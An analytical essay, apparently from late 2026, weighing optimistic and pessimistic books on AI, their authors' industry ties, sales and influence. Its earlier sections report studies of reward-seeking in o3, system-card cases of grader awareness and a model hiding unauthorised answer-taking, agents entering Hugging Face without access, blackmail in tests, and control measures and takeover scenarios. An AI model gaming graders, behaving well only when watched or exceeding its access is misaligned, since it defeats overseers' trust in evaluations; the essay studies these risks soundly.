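| Version of o3 | If it believed the grader rewards finishing | If it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

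The last column shows how much the model's honesty depended on what it predicted would score well. This dependence grew greatly during training. The 9% is also worrying, because a company whose grader rewarded honesty would have seen broken promises fall from 24% to 9% and concluded that its model was becoming more trustworthy.

A companion post, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues' *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), describes several checks on the method. When the documents set users against a fictional European law, with no grader involved, the models' preferences changed comparatively little during training. The researchers also trained three models, each to please a known party (the user, the grader or OpenAI's leaders), and their measure identified the right party each time on short programming tasks. A model that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on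 tests shifted 86 points toward the grader's supposed taste in programming style, compared with 33 for the original model. A second cheating model shifted much less.

The study tested versions of o3 that the public never used, and safety training might have changed the result. The increase also varied from test to test. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect didn't appear. The two models differ in many ways, so this doesn't refute the finding about o3, but it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce a reward-seeker.

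Developers' reports on new models, known as system cards, contain related evidence. Højmark and colleagues cite the card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the model's internal activity detected awareness of the grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. Anthropic's card for Fable 5 reports that the model increasingly tracks whether it could exploit its surroundings for reward, and that this can affect its behavior. The card for Claude Mythos describes a model that obtained correct answers without permission and then tried to avoid looking suspicious. These reports make a good score on an alignment test harder to interpret, though they don't show how often a model would misbehave in ordinary use.

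*Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, by Redwood Research, argues that misalignment in practice increasingly consists of models taking unintended actions to do well in training and tests, though it describes this behaviour as still somewhat incoherent. An AI that seeks high marks is also less frightening than one that seeks to rule the world, and a developer can partly control it by controlling the marks. But the third premise applies to marks as well, because a sufficiently capable system could get them more reliably by taking over the marking than by doing the work.

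The closest thing to an example of AI pursuing goals nobody intended is the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. *Whoever Defines the Reward Defines the Intelligence* (Brinsa, 2026) says that the models were only taking a test of their hacking ability, for which OpenAI had relaxed some of their usual restrictions, and that they had developed no political agenda of their own.

### Why training might spread such habits

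A theory published on 3 December 2026 may help to explain these results. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, by Apollo Research staff and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood, describes a way to measure the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. The team tested it on several models and training set-ups. The theory predicts that if developers use the same amount of computing on more varied tasks, training will favour strategies that work across all of them, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* had already proposed a similar hypothesis based on a simple mathematical model.

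A trick for cheating at one kind of programming exercise is useless in a chemistry question, so training on many subjects reinforces it only occasionally. A habit of predicting what the grader will reward helps in every subject, but so does honest work. The variety of subjects alone therefore doesn't explain why training would favor pleasing the grader over honest work, though the grader's mistakes could.

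Suppose the grader rewards what the developers want in 98% of tasks and something else in the other 2%. A model that always does what the developers want will succeed 98% of the time, while one that perfectly anticipates what the grader rewards will succeed every time. If the two strategies start out equally likely and each round of training multiplies their relative likelihood by their success rates, the second will be about 7.5 times as likely as the first after 100 rounds and more than 400 times as likely after 300. Real training is messier than this, but a small grading error can matter a lot if training keeps rewarding behavior that exploits it.

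### Training good behaviour

Some evidence also supports the optimists on the second premise. In June 2026, OpenAI reported that it had used reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios to encourage good traits. The models improved on dozens of tests of aligned behaviour, including in subjects outside their training, and the improvement lasted when people tried to undermine it. If good habits spread from one subject to another in this way, developers don't have to foresee every situation. But a model that had learned what graders like would also do well on these tests.

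Other work shows how imprecise developers' control still is. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, report that deleting examples of a bad trait from the training data is often a surprisingly poor way to remove it. They studied a version of Google's Gemini trained on answers written by another model, its teacher. This version was confused about dates and would resort to blackmail in a highly contrived test. Removing certain prompts from the training data didn't fix these problems, but having a different teacher answer the same prompts did. The traits had apparently been passed on through answers that seemed harmless. Good traits may be passed on in the same way, which could help developers.

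Punishing bad behaviour may only teach a model to cheat in ways that the monitor doesn't notice. Hu, Ward and colleagues tested an alternative in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (2026). When a monitor caught a model cheating, they confined what the model learned from that attempt to a separate set of weights, which they removed after training. In small models, this also prevented cheating that the monitor had missed. The method hasn't yet been tried on anything like a leading model, but it is the kind of progress that Kurzweil is counting on.

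So the second premise is true of today's methods, in that training shapes behaviour strongly but not reliably. This doesn't rule out better methods in the future.

### Stories that nobody can test

Two essays make a stronger case for optimism than most of the books do. One, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), replies to Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It objects that the book relies on parables and makes no predictions that could prove it wrong. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu founded Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world.

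Yudkowsky and Soares cite some real misbehaviour, including blackmail by Claude and flattery by ChatGPT, as a sign that AI systems have "alien drives". Barnett and colleagues point out that blackmail and flattery are very human, and that millions of people use AI every day and hardly ever catch it plotting to kill anyone. Without specific evidence, we shouldn't believe that the AI is only pretending to be harmless, just as we shouldn't believe that a colleague who brings home-made cookies to work is planning to poison the office.

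A model's friendliness gives us less reason to trust it than the colleague's does, because AI companies train their models to seem friendly and nobody trained her to. The late version of o3 resembles a colleague who brings in cookies only when her boss is deciding on her pay. That doesn't mean she would poison anyone, but we would want to know how she behaves after the decision. Human motives aren't necessarily safe either. One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, which republished the essay, said that a superintelligent human with selfish preferences would be dangerous too.

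The essay's best technical point is that training an AI differs from evolution, from which Yudkowsky and Soares take their comparison with junk food. Evolution can change only genes, which influence behaviour indirectly. The human genome has about three billion letters, far too few to specify each of the brain's connections, which probably number 100 trillion or more. Training adjusts every connection in an AI directly. Barnett and colleagues think training is more like bringing up a child. If everyone around a child regards lending money at interest as immoral, the child will probably grow up to think so too.

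This weakens the claim that an AI's goals will be practically impossible to predict. But direct control over the connections only helps developers get what they reward, which may not be what they want. Similarly, parents who praise a child for honesty may raise an honest child or one who learns when to look honest.

Some of the essay's readers replied that an argument can be sound before anyone has data, particularly when it concerns systems that don't exist yet. That is true, but Barnett and his co-authors asked only that the theory make predictions about earlier systems. The reward-seeking study is close to what they asked for, because it could have come out either way. It supported the pessimists on o3 but not on Olmo 3. The study also fits the essay, which named reward hacking (cheating to get a high score) among the most plausible future risks. People still disagree about whether this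 behavior is an early form of the catastrophe or an ordinary fault.

### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor regard an AI's pursuit of unintended goals as an ordinary fault. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they accept that AI will probably keep getting more capable, but doubt that this must make it more powerful, meaning more able to change its surroundings. They argue that people have become powerful through their tools, and that people with AI will be hard for an AI to beat. They would rather stop AI from becoming very powerful than rely on giving a very powerful AI the right goals, which MIRI hopes to do but doubts anyone can.

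They point out that engineers have many ways to do this besides having a person approve every decision. A bank's AI might have access only to the accounts it needs. Automatic limits could halt it if it moved too much money, as stock exchanges halt trading in a crash. Auditors could inspect it regularly, and a simpler, more reliable program could watch it between inspections. These defences would work whether the AI was misaligned, had made a mistake or was following a criminal's orders, so nobody has to understand its motives first.

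Narayanan and Kapoor also think nobody would give much power to an AI that took instructions dangerously literally. If a robot told to fetch paper clips as quickly as possible stole them, its owner would shut it down long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. They treat deception by AI as an engineering problem and note that defenders can examine a model's internals and use other AI systems to help.

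The robot is a good answer to the version of the paper-clip story in which the AI misunderstands its orders, but a poor one to a system that understands them perfectly and behaves well because it is being tested. Such a system would pass every early test and be promoted. MIRI compares testing a superintelligence this way to judging whether someone would abuse power by watching them play a board game.

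The essay also assumes that organisations will hand over power slowly, after an AI has proved reliable. Hospitals and airlines may well do so. But the software company that Mollick describes has already forbidden its staff to review code, and OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face without anyone granting them access. People did discover the intrusion, and better security, which Narayanan and Kapoor would recommend, might have prevented it. They leave military AI out of their analysis, a large omission because armies have the strongest reasons to hand over power early.

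They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show it to be zero. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth until better measurements settled the question. The comparison represents the uncertainty fairly, but the asteroid's path didn't depend on how long astronomers took to measure it. Companies are building stronger AI while researchers study current systems.

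### How sudden will the change be?

Much of the dispute is about the fifth premise. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a period when AI is too weak to resist correction, followed by one when it is strong enough to kill everyone. They argue that any method for making AI safe has to be developed in the first period and work on the first try in the second. Barnett and colleagues reply that there are many levels of power between the two. Microsoft, for example, can't easily take over the world, but nobody could easily shut it down either. They expect AI to pass through a similar stage, in which it sometimes resists control and people learn from the failures.

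Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, agrees that Yudkowsky and Soares don't show why the break should be so sharp. He suggests they may expect something like the jump from chimpanzees to people, where a brain several times larger made an enormous difference. He thinks that without such a jump, developers could keep using each generation of AI to make the next one safer. But gradual change helps only if the failures along the way are visible. If an AI had learned to behave well whenever people could still correct it, they would learn little from watching it, however slowly it improved.

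MIRI pictures a superintelligence as, at a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times as fast as people, which would give them almost 200 years of thinking every week. MIRI admits that experiments would slow them down, but expects them to find ways around much of the delay. Kraus is less sure they could, especially if the AI were only moderately cleverer than people. He adds that such an AI might face billions of other AI systems, some of them on our side. Yudkowsky and Soares think those systems would cooperate with one another and exclude people, so Kraus's reply also depends on how well developers can align those systems.

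Kraus thinks the best reason for hope may be that AI could do much of the research on alignment. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that any AI clever enough to solve alignment would be too dangerous to trust, and that people can't tell good solutions from bad ones. The second point matters because people can use work from an AI they don't trust if they can check it. In recent mathematics, they can accept such an AI's proofs because the program Lean checks every step, but nobody has a similar program for checking that an AI will still behave well when it no longer has to. If researchers could build even a rough one, they could safely use much cleverer systems.

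Kraus also objects that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* assumes the world will do nothing. In the book's story, the makers of a superhuman AI named Sable do no real safety testing, and no country meaningfully regulates AI. In reality, outside evaluators have begun to work inside leading labs, and three company heads have asked for a slower pace. This supports Kraus's objection, although asking for a slower pace doesn't mean that companies will slow down.

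The two sides would act very differently on the same evidence. According to The Argument, Yudkowsky thinks that if a plane has an even chance of crashing, people should ground it before running tests. Narayanan and Kapoor think restricting AI to a few licensed developers would do its own harm by concentrating power. They would rather spread AI widely and strengthen society's defences. They support some measures whichever view of the risk is right, such as making companies more open about their systems, but they doubt that compromise will work for the rest. For example, publishing powerful models helps people defend themselves against ordinary misuse, but it could also release a superintelligence that nobody can control.

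## Do the authors' ties to AI companies undermine their case?

The evidence on misalignment is unsettled, so readers have to rely partly on the judgement of people who know the technology well. Most of the optimistic authors know it well because they work in the industry, invest in it or get early access to its products.

### Who has a stake in what

| Author | Tie | When | Where readers can find it |
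|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffman | Director of Microsoft | Since 2017 | Introduction to *Superagency* |
| Hoffman | Donor to OpenAI, then investor and director | Gave in 2015, invested in 2019, on the board from 2019 to early 2023 | Introduction |
| Hoffman | Co-founder of Inflection AI, which makes a chatbot | 2022 | Introduction |
| Hoffman | Co-founder of Manas AI, which designs drugs | January 2025 | Not in the introduction |
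| Hoffman | Investor in Anthropic | By June 2026 | Not in the introduction |
| Kurzweil | Researcher at Google | Since 2012 | Book jacket |
| Khan | Early access to GPT-4 from OpenAI | 2022 | Opening of *Brave New Words* |
| Khan | Free computing from Microsoft for teachers' use of Khanmigo | May 2024 | Announced after the book came out |
| Socher | Head of Recursive and You.com, founder of an AI investment fund | At publication in 2026 | Publisher's page |
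| Mollick | Early access to new models, but no payment by his account | At least 2025 and 2026 | His newsletter |
| Bostrom | No commercial tie like the others' | – | – |

Hoffman has the most ties, and he lists most of them himself. Manas AI launched in the same week as the book, probably too late for him to include it. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Reid Hoffman says SpaceX is 'not an AI company'*, describes him as an investor in both Anthropic and OpenAI but gives no date for the Anthropic investment. If Hoffman made it after the book came out, he couldn't have disclosed it there.

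The introduction also leaves out that in March 2024 Microsoft, where Hoffman was a director, hired his Inflection co-founder Mustafa Suleyman and most of Inflection's staff. Hoffman told Goldman that start-ups like Inflection had proved unable to train the largest models, so the people who wanted to keep building such models "should go with Microsoft".

In the same interview, Hoffman agreed that his original donation to OpenAI had earned him a tax deduction and no shares. A spokesperson added that he had later invested in OpenAI's for-profit arm through his charitable foundation, and that any gains would support his philanthropy. That investment therefore shouldn't make him richer, although his foundation will have more to give away if OpenAI succeeds. He also has an indirect interest as a Microsoft director, because Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI and pays its directors partly in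 Microsoft shares.

Socher's book and business are the most closely connected, because his main forecast is also his company's plan. According to The Next Web's *A four-month-old startup just raised $650 million to build AI* (2026), Recursive raised the $650 million in May at a valuation of $4.65 billion, when it had fewer than 30 employees and no product. Nvidia and AMD, which make the chips it will need, were among the investors. GV, Alphabet's investment arm, co-led the funding. Its *Recursive Superintelligence* summarises the company's idea as AI is code, and AI can now write code. SiliconANGLE's *Recursive Superintelligence raises $650M to build self-improving AI models* (2026) adds that investors valued You.com, Socher's other company, at $1.5 billion in 2025.

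A company that does not yet have anything to sell depends on investors believing that self-improving AI is possible and desirable. *The Eureka Machine* came out four months after the funding, and its publisher lists "funders" first among the people who should read it.

### Access without payment

Mollick, by contrast, told readers of his newsletter, One Useful Thing, in August 2025 that he takes no money from any AI lab, has no agreements with them except promises of confidentiality, and doesn't show them his posts in advance. In *Ethan Mollick on AI* (Topol and Mollick, 2026), the cardiologist Eric Topol says this independence puts Mollick in a rare group of experts.

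His university and lab have closer ties. Wharton partnered with OpenAI in 2024, the first business school to do so, according to The Daily Pennsylvanian (2025). Mark Pincus, who founded the games company Zynga, gave Mollick's lab $5 million to explore uses of AI in business and education. Wharton Generative AI Labs lists a senior fellow who leads product development for Google AI Studio. Mollick also co-founded a start-up and advises others, according to Knowledge at Wharton. None of this contradicts his statement, which is about money from AI labs.

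Early access is also valuable to a writer. People read Mollick partly because he can describe a model on the day it comes out, and the company decides who gets it early. In *GPT-5*, Wildeford complained that many people with early access would praise a model "no matter what". He didn't name Mollick, who had called GPT-5 "a big deal" before OpenAI published its official test results. Wildeford reported that evaluators with good track records saw only an incremental improvement.

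But Mollick does criticise the models. He found that about two-thirds of the time GPT-5 treated a hard drawing task as easy and produced a poor picture. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) describes how he used Fable 5.2 before its launch to build a website about a poetry course. The first version was accurate but joyless, and the next was a children's game with bells. He also stopped the model from launching a business because he worried that it would take customers' money and give them something poor in return. His access doesn't seem to have made him overconfident either. In May 2026 he told several hundred corporate leaders that he talks to AI labs and chief executives all the time and that "nobody knows anything", Fortune (2026) reported.

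Khan runs a non-profit, so he has no shares that would rise if Khanmigo succeeded. But he built his organisation's best-known AI product on OpenAI's model and then wrote a book about how well such products could work, so he would have found it awkward to conclude that they didn't. This makes his later admission that Khanmigo was "a non-event" for many students more convincing than his earlier hopes.

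### Praise from colleagues

Some of the people who endorse a book have an interest in its success. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, praised *Superagency*, and Hoffman sits on Microsoft's board, which Nadella answers to. Nadella also predicted in his endorsement that workers will increasingly use AI agents, which Microsoft sells, as "trustworthy tools".

The jacket of Kurzweil's book has praise from Suleyman, who by then ran Microsoft's AI division, and from Vint Cerf, a colleague at Google. The jacket gives both men's employers, so readers can take those ties into account. But it describes Peter Diamandis only as the founder of XPRIZE, although he and Kurzweil also founded Singularity University together. Kurzweil later endorsed the book by Diamandis and Kotler, and Kotler endorsed Socher's.

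The publisher's page for Socher's book gives less information about its endorsers. It introduces Peter Norvig as the co-author of a well-known AI textbook, but he also advises Socher's new company, Recursive, according to The Next Web. It describes Christopher Manning as a Stanford professor, but he and Socher are both listed as investment partners on AIX Ventures' *Meet The Team* page. Manning praises Socher for "standing against the swirling money of AI", although Recursive had just raised $650 million.

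People in a small field tend to know one another, and Norvig and Manning, both leading experts, may well have liked the book on its merits. Their praise is still weaker evidence than praise from an expert with no connection to the author, and a brief note about the connection would have let readers judge for themselves. Kirkus Reviews and Publishers Weekly also praised the book.

### Hoffman's defence

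In their introduction, Hoffman and Beato answer the charge that Hoffman's optimism is hype meant to earn him money. Writing in the first person, Hoffman says he invests because he believes AI can do great good. He adds that seeing AI's progress firsthand through his work has strengthened this belief, and that he watches for dangers because he wants the technology to succeed.

This is probably sincere, and it is a good answer to anyone who thinks he is lying, but a weaker one to the charge of bias, because someone who invests out of honest belief then has a reason to keep believing. Hoffman himself describes this problem earlier in the introduction, where he says that competing groups are "generally adept at rationalizing self-interest in the name of the greater good".

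He is right that involvement also brings knowledge. The Cato Institute's reviewer cited Kurzweil's job at Google as a sign that he was especially knowledgeable about AI. Readers who ignored everyone with ties to the industry would miss most of the people who have seen the strongest models before release. Kurzweil published his forecast of human-level AI long before Google hired him in 2012, so the job can't have given him the idea, though it may make him less willing to abandon it.

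### Arguments and assurances

A conflict of interest can't refute an argument whose steps readers can check. The arithmetic in favour of wide release, for example, is the same whoever presents it. Hoffman is most cautious about models with published weights, which compete with those OpenAI and Anthropic sell. That coincidence is worth noting, but his reason is that nobody can recall a model once its weights are published, and his investments don't make that reason any weaker.

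An author's ties to AI companies matter much more when readers have to take a claim on trust. Hoffman suspects that chatbots have prevented more suicides than they have caused, but only the companies have the data to check this. Zack Kass, who used to work at OpenAI, says people have "proven" good at alignment. Such statements deserve less weight than they would from a disinterested expert.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that a product is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. An independent tester would call it safe 90% of the time if it were safe and 30% of the time if it weren't. Its maker would call it safe 99% of the time if it were safe and 80% of the time if it weren't. The chance that the product is safe would then rise from 50% to 75% if the tester called it safe, but only to about 55% if the maker did.

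| Who is speaking | If they call it safe, the chance that it is | If they call it unsafe, the chance that it is |
|---|---|---|
| Independent tester | 75% | 88% |
| Maker | 55% | 95% |

The maker's reassurance barely changes the odds, but its warning is even more convincing than the tester's. By this reasoning, Hoffman's statement in September 2026 that AI carries "genuine existential risk" should count for more than his earlier confidence. But a warning isn't always against the speaker's interest. Gebru and her co-authors thought talk of powerful digital minds was itself hype, and Karpf pointed out that a slowdown could help Anthropic keep its lead.

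A financial interest can also affect what an author chooses to mention. In June 2026 Hoffman called Elon Musk's company xAI "a complete train wreck" and said that its rivals Anthropic and OpenAI both had room to "win incredibly". Lichtenberg notes that all 11 of xAI's original co-founders had left, which gives some support to Hoffman's low opinion of the company. But someone with no money in Anthropic or OpenAI might have said more about their troubles.

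### How much funding changes drug research

Researchers have measured the effect of such interests in medicine, where companies pay for many of the studies of their own products. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by the medical evidence organisation Cochrane, covers 75 papers comparing studies funded by manufacturers with studies funded by others.

Manufacturers' studies were 27% more likely than independent ones to find that the product worked (likely range 17% to 37%) and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (19% to 51%). If half of the independent studies of a drug found that it worked, about 64% of the manufacturer's would. Cochrane's reviewers rated the evidence as moderate in quality for the results and low for the conclusions.

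The reviewers found no difference between the companies' studies and others on most standard measures of method, and the companies' studies did better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who had received which treatment. But those studies' conclusions matched their results less often. Medical Xpress (2017) lists other ways a sponsor can influence a study, such as how it frames the question and which results it reports. A company might compare its drug with too small a dose of a rival's. Similarly, a popular book can quote every source accurately and still mislead readers through its choice of sources.

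We can't apply the 27% to books about AI, though. Sponsors pay for drug studies, but there is no evidence that an AI company paid any of these authors to write a book. A trial's result can also be classified as favourable or not, while there is no agreed way to score a forecast for 2045. The authors may also have joined the industry because they were already optimistic, so their ties could be a result of their views as well as an influence on them. Still, Cochrane's figures show that an interest can matter even in work with strict methods and expert reviewers, and popular books have fewer such checks.

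### People who warn have interests too

The same test applies to authors who think AI is dangerous. Musk signed the 2023 pause letter in the month he set up xAI, which stood to gain if its competitors stopped. The Future of Life Institute, which published the letter, got most of its money from Vitalik Buterin, a co-creator of Ethereum, who gave it cryptocurrency then worth about $665 million in 2021. MIRI depends on donors who fear AI, and Yudkowsky and Soares have a book to sell. Yudkowsky has also argued for more than 20 years that superintelligence could be disastrous, so he would find it painful to discover he was wrong.

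Critics who focus on present harms have interests of their own. Gebru runs a research institute that relies on grants, and she left Google in 2020 after a dispute over the "Stochastic Parrots" paper. Bostrom's research institute at Oxford, which closed in April 2024, received some of the money that Musk gave for AI safety in 2015. If the money influenced him, it would more likely have made him too worried about AI than too hopeful.

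So readers should also discount the estimate by MIRI's leaders that extinction is more than 90% likely without government action, since it rests largely on the leaders' own judgement. Readers can put more trust in the experiment on reward-seeking in o3. Apollo Research exists to find misalignment, but its partner in the study, OpenAI, would presumably have preferred not to find any in its own model. Other researchers can also try the method, and one already has.

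The two sides' financial interests differ greatly. Socher's company is worth billions of dollars if investors keep believing in self-improving AI, whereas many safety researchers at charities could earn more by joining the companies they criticise. Geoffrey Hinton quit his job at Google in May 2023 so he could speak freely about the risks.

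## Who read the books, and what did they change?

An author's stake in AI matters to the public only if the book persuades somebody. The optimists wrote for readers as different as office managers and philosophers. Several of their books sold well for a short time, but it is much harder to find a decision that any of the books changed.

### How the books found their readers

Hoffman took *Superagency* to executives first. On 27 January 2025, the day before it came out, he gave a lecture at Wharton and taught in the school's executive course, "Leading an AI-Powered Future". Knowledge at Wharton reports that he filled the room and that thousands more watched live on LinkedIn. People on the course got the book before it went on sale. One of them reviewed it on Goodreads that day and thought its attitude to regulation was understandable, given that Hoffman sits on Microsoft's board.

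The publisher describes *Superagency* on Goodreads as "taught at UPenn's Wharton and Stanford". Its author, Hoffman, was one of the teachers at Wharton, at least, so this is weaker evidence of academic interest than if a professor had chosen the book independently. Hoffman also hosts two podcasts, *Possible* and *Masters of Scale*. Little Free Library, a charity that supports neighbourhood book-sharing boxes, promoted *Superagency* on its website, so the book also reached people who weren't shopping for one.

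Mollick already had a large following through his newsletter, and *Co-Intelligence* gave those readers a manual to pass on to colleagues. Penguin Random House, in *Ethan Mollick*, says that *The Economist* and the *Financial Times* named it a book of the year. The company describes *Co-Existence* more warily, promising that Mollick will help readers keep their own judgement and avoid depending too much on "systems designed to persuade and imitate". By 2026 the publisher evidently thought that people who use AI at work would pay for advice on protecting themselves from it as well as on using it.

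Khan already had an audience of teachers who used Khan Academy, and Kurzweil had readers who had followed his forecasts for decades. Bostrom aimed *Deep Utopia* at philosophers, and his website carries praise from several, including Thaddeus Metz, whose theory of meaning the book discusses. The website also carries a one-word endorsement from Elon Musk, "Yeah." Award judges seem to have been unsure how to classify the book. It won one prize for fiction, in the "intrigue" category, and an honourable mention in another for religion and spirituality.

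### One week at number nine

Four of the books in this debate reached the *New York Times* hardcover bestseller list, including Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the best-known recent warning about AI.

| Book | Place | Date of the list |
|---|---|---|
| *The Singularity Is Nearer* | 4 | 14 and 21 July 2024 |
| *Co-Intelligence* | 9 | April 2024 |
| *Superagency* | 9 | 16 February 2025 |
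| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | 8 | Autumn 2025 |

Kurzweil ranked highest of the four. He was fourth in *New York Times Hardcover Nonfiction Bestsellers* (2024) on 14 July and again a week later. The New York Times ranked Mollick ninth. *Superagency* entered at number nine, according to the copy of the list at the City of Lubbock's public library in Texas, but was not on the next list.

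The *New York Times* ranks books from its own survey of sellers and doesn't publish the sales numbers. Publishers Weekly's *Hardcover Frontlist Nonfiction* (2025) prints figures from BookScan, a service that collects them from American booksellers. Its top 25 for the week ending 1 February doesn't include *Superagency*, which the *Times* ranked ninth for the same week. Sales on the BookScan list range from 126,980 copies for a self-help book by Mel Robbins down to 2,822 for the book in 25th place, so BookScan can't have counted more than 2,822 for Hoffman and Beato's book. Five books that the *Times* ranked below *Superagency* each sold more than 3,000 copies.

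The two lists draw on different sellers, and large orders from companies may explain some of the gap. Porchlight, a bookseller that gives bulk discounts, put *Superagency* first in its *January 2025 Business Bestsellers* (2025), although the book was on sale for only the last four days of that month. Kurzweil's book came first in Porchlight's *July 2024 Nonfiction Bestsellers* (2024). Porchlight offered *Superagency*, which has a list price of $32, for $27.20 a copy, or $20.16 each for orders of at least 500. A company could therefore buy 500 copies for about $10,000, and one or two such orders might be enough to top a specialist list. Porchlight doesn't publish its sales figures, so we can't tell how many copies went to companies or how many of those were read.

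*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which warns about AI, sold on a similar scale. It reached number eight on the New York Times hardcover list and number seven on the list that also counts e-books, according to *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The post celebrated the result, which it said the book's authors and much of the forum's community had "tried really hard" to bring about, so a determined group of supporters probably helped this book too. One person asked what the placing meant, since the book had few Amazon reviews, and another replied that bookshops consider the list when deciding what to stock. By the week ending 27 September 2025, its second on sale, the book was outside the Publishers Weekly top 25, where the 25th book sold 3,694 copies.

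Books on either side of the argument about AI sold far fewer copies than warnings about phones and screens. When *Superagency* entered the list, the top two places belonged to Chris Hayes's *The Sirens' Call*, about companies that compete for people's attention, and Jonathan Haidt's *The Anxious Generation*, about what phones do to children. Haidt's book had been on the list for 45 weeks and was still selling more than 9,000 copies a week. One possible reason is that parents can see their children using phones but still have to imagine the benefits and dangers of superintelligence.

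### What readers and reviewers made of them

Of the 1,108 people who had rated *Superagency* on Goodreads, about 44% gave it four or five stars and 21% gave it one or two. The average was 3.3. Several had bought it expecting a book about AI agents because of the title, but found chapters on cars and maps. Two readers described it as a reply to the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who has written gloomily about AI, although Harari had praised the book. A friendlier reader thought people who already believed in AI's future would love it, but anyone who wanted both sides might not.

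That reader's comment illustrates Hoffman's problem. He wanted to reach people undecided about AI, but anyone who spends $32 on a book subtitled *What Could Possibly Go Right with Our AI Future* probably already wants to hear good news. Some sceptics did read it. One said he had picked it up expecting to disagree, so as not to live in a bubble, and disliked it even more than he had expected.

Critics of nearly all these books ask whom the author means by "we". Hibbard asked this of Kurzweil in 2005, Ridley asked it of Mollick in 2024, and Kirkus Reviews raised a similar question about Diamandis and Kotler. Ordinary readers of *Superagency* made the same complaint more bluntly. One wrote that the people gaining agency from AI today are "those who already have agency", and another doubted that billionaires would allow the future Hoffman describes. Gebru and her co-authors had warned about the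 concentration of power before most of the books came out. The objection recurs because the authors tend to write as though humanity made its decisions together. This objection would still apply if AI were perfectly safe.

Writers close to the AI safety movement responded most fully to Bostrom, who shares many of their fears. Scott Alexander and Peter McCluskey reviewed *Deep Utopia* at length and argued mainly about purpose and meaning, since Bostrom assumes in the book that the danger has passed. LessWrong's review of *Co-Intelligence* was short and labelled "mini". Aza Raskin, who is more concerned with the harm technology companies already do, challenged Hoffman in a debate.

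Other books drew different kinds of critics. Literary and political magazines reviewed Kurzweil's book, and people who had worked as teachers argued about Khan's. Trade reviewers, who write brief notices for bookshops and libraries, covered the books by Kass, by Diamandis and Kotler, and by Socher. Khan's critics were well placed to judge his book because teachers know whether children ask for help. Trade reviewers were much less suited to Socher's, since they don't have the space, or usually the training, to ask how anyone would control a self-improving superintelligence.

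### Did anyone act differently?

It is easy to show that somebody cited a book, and fairly easy to show that somebody follows its advice. To show that the book changed a decision, we also need some idea of what the person would have done without it.

The clearest attempt to use *Superagency* in politics comes from Colorado. In May 2024 the state passed the first American law that broadly restricts how private companies use AI. In a special session in August 2025, legislators delayed the start of the law from February to June 2026. The investor Brad Feld later presented the book as a better model. Following Hoffman, he argued that Colorado should have let companies deploy their systems, measured any resulting discrimination, and then worked out how to fix it.

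The book can't have started that retreat. Governor Jared Polis signed the law with reservations, and within a month he, the attorney general and the bill's sponsor had promised to revise it, about seven months before *Superagency* came out. Feld didn't need converting either, since he was already tired of predictions of an AI apocalypse. Hoffman gave him a clear way to put an argument that he and many others in Colorado were already making. That is influence, because a campaigner with a good phrase may persuade people who would never read the book, but the sequence of events doesn't show that the book changed any votes.

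Feld's proposal also leaves out a requirement that companies collect and release figures on how AI systems treat applicants. The state would need those figures to measure discrimination, because a rejected applicant can't see how the system treated everyone else. Hoffman accepted a similar duty when he agreed with Raskin that companies should answer questions about suicides.

Hoffman may have more influence in person than in print. At Wharton he repeated a comparison he had already made to friends who work in European government, in which America and China play a World Cup match and Europe wants to be the referee. He told his friends that referees never win. Officials who know him can hear his views without reading the book, so if one of them later opposed a rule on AI, it would be hard to tell whether the book or a conversation had persuaded them.

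Mollick's advice has reached universities. Arnold applied his categories to her own university work. IE University in Spain also lists his *Co-Intelligence* in its book catalogue, but this is weaker evidence because the listing doesn't prove that any course uses the book.

Mollick's influence is harder to trace in workplaces. Many companies now tell staff to keep a human in the loop, but engineers used that phrase long before he did. "Jagged frontier" is a better clue, since he and his colleagues introduced it in 2023, but a manager who uses it could have found it in their paper or his newsletter rather than his book. Companies also had many other reasons to try AI, including competitors using it and software firms selling it.

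Khan Academy launched Khanmigo in March 2023, about 14 months before *Brave New Words* came out, so the first schools to adopt it did so without the book. The same month the book came out, Microsoft offered free computing that let teachers use Khanmigo at no charge. If teachers' use rose that summer, the price explains it at least as well as the book does. In the Tennessee trial, the researchers decided which grades got the program, so its use there doesn't show whether the book had persuaded anyone. The trial also found that a district's decision to buy Khanmigo doesn't mean that its students use it.

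### A country that thinks AI is moving too fast

The American public is worried about AI, even if the optimists set out to calm it. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), 64% of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and 8% said too slowly. Our World in Data compared five surveys and reached the conclusion in its article's title, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026). The article also cites a September Quinnipiac poll in which 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

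These figures don't show that the books failed, because even a very successful book would have too small an effect to detect in them. If a book sold a million copies in the United States and changed the minds of half its buyers, that would be 500,000 people out of roughly 270 million adults, or about 0.2%. A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of around three percentage points, or about eight million adults. For the same reason, the 73% can't be attributed to Yudkowsky and Soares.

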